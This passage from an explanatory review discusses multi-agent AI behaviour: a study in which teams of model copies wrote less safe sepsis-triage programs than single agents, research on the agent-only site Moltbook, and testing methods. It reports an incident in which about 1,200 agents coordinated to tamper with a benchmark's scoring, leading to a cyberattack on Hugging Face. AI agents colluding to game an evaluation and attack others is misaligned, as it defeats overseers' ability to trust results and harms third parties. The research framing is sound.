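In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause. In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, because each patient treated cost $4,000 and each one sent home cost $500. To meet the 95 per cent target, a program had to catch at least 27 of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients, which cost at least $1,445 per patient.

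A team of one manager and eight programmers, all copies of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, produced programs that caught far fewer cases than a single agent's programs did, with an average gap of 59 percentage points. The gap was about 5 points for Claude Opus 4.1 and about 1 point for Sonnet 4.6. But on another task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models. Neither a model's general ability nor its result on one task reliably predicted how a team would behave on another task.

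Team members tended to stay within their own part of the program and were less likely to check whether the whole program was safe. Peer review and a group chat did not reliably help. Putting one agent in charge of safety and having the manager write down the safety requirements brought teams' safety back to the level of single agents. However, a single agent is responsible for the whole program rather than one part, so the comparison changes each agent's responsibility as well as the number of agents. A fairer test would give the single agent the same narrow assignment it will have in the team.

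### Moltbook and other observed communities

Moltbook, a discussion site meant only for AI agents, opened in January 2026. According to *Let There Be Claws* (2026), the site reported more than 1.5 million sign-ups by 2 February. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) counts about 185,000 active agents, with over 4 million posts and 19 million comments, and finds many of the same statistical patterns seen on human forums.

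Researchers disagree about whether the agents influence one another. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and reports that they respond strongly to social rewards and adopt the norms of particular communities. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) finds "interaction without influence": agents ignore feedback, and their writing seems to depend on their underlying model or initial instructions. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) suggests that much of the activity may be a shallow imitation of human conversation.

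Observation alone can't show whether agents on Moltbook developed a shared behavior by interacting. If a thousand agents start using the same phrase, they may have copied it from one another, or their owners may have told them to use it. They may also have produced it independently because they run on the same model, or on models trained on the same human forums. Human interference is possible, since *Form Without Function* (2026) cites a security report whose title calls Moltbook "The AI Social Network Any Human Can Control". In the naming game, researchers knew each agent's instructions, chose its partners at random and could start again, but nobody has those controls on Moltbook.

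Observation can still reveal behaviour that nobody thought to test for. Passaro and colleagues mention that in July 2026, about 1,200 agents at OpenAI exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents coordinated efforts to tamper with the scoring of a benchmark they were working on, which led to a successful cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face. Without comparable runs of single agents, the incident doesn't show how much working as a group contributed to this behaviour.

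### Testing models one at a time

A developer who finds no bias or unsafe behaviour in a single model can't assume that a group of its copies will have none. Ashery and colleagues call for testing groups as well. The later work suggests that those tests should vary the number of agents, their connections, the histories they have seen and the jobs they are given.

Better tests of single agents would help too. In the naming game, a complete table of one agent's responses was enough to predict the group's behavior. But that table had only 1,365 entries because the agents chose between two words and remembered five games. With ten words, it would need about ten billion. Agents doing real work read long messages and files, so nobody can list all their possible histories. Developers will have to find a simpler description of how agents respond, or run the group and observe it.
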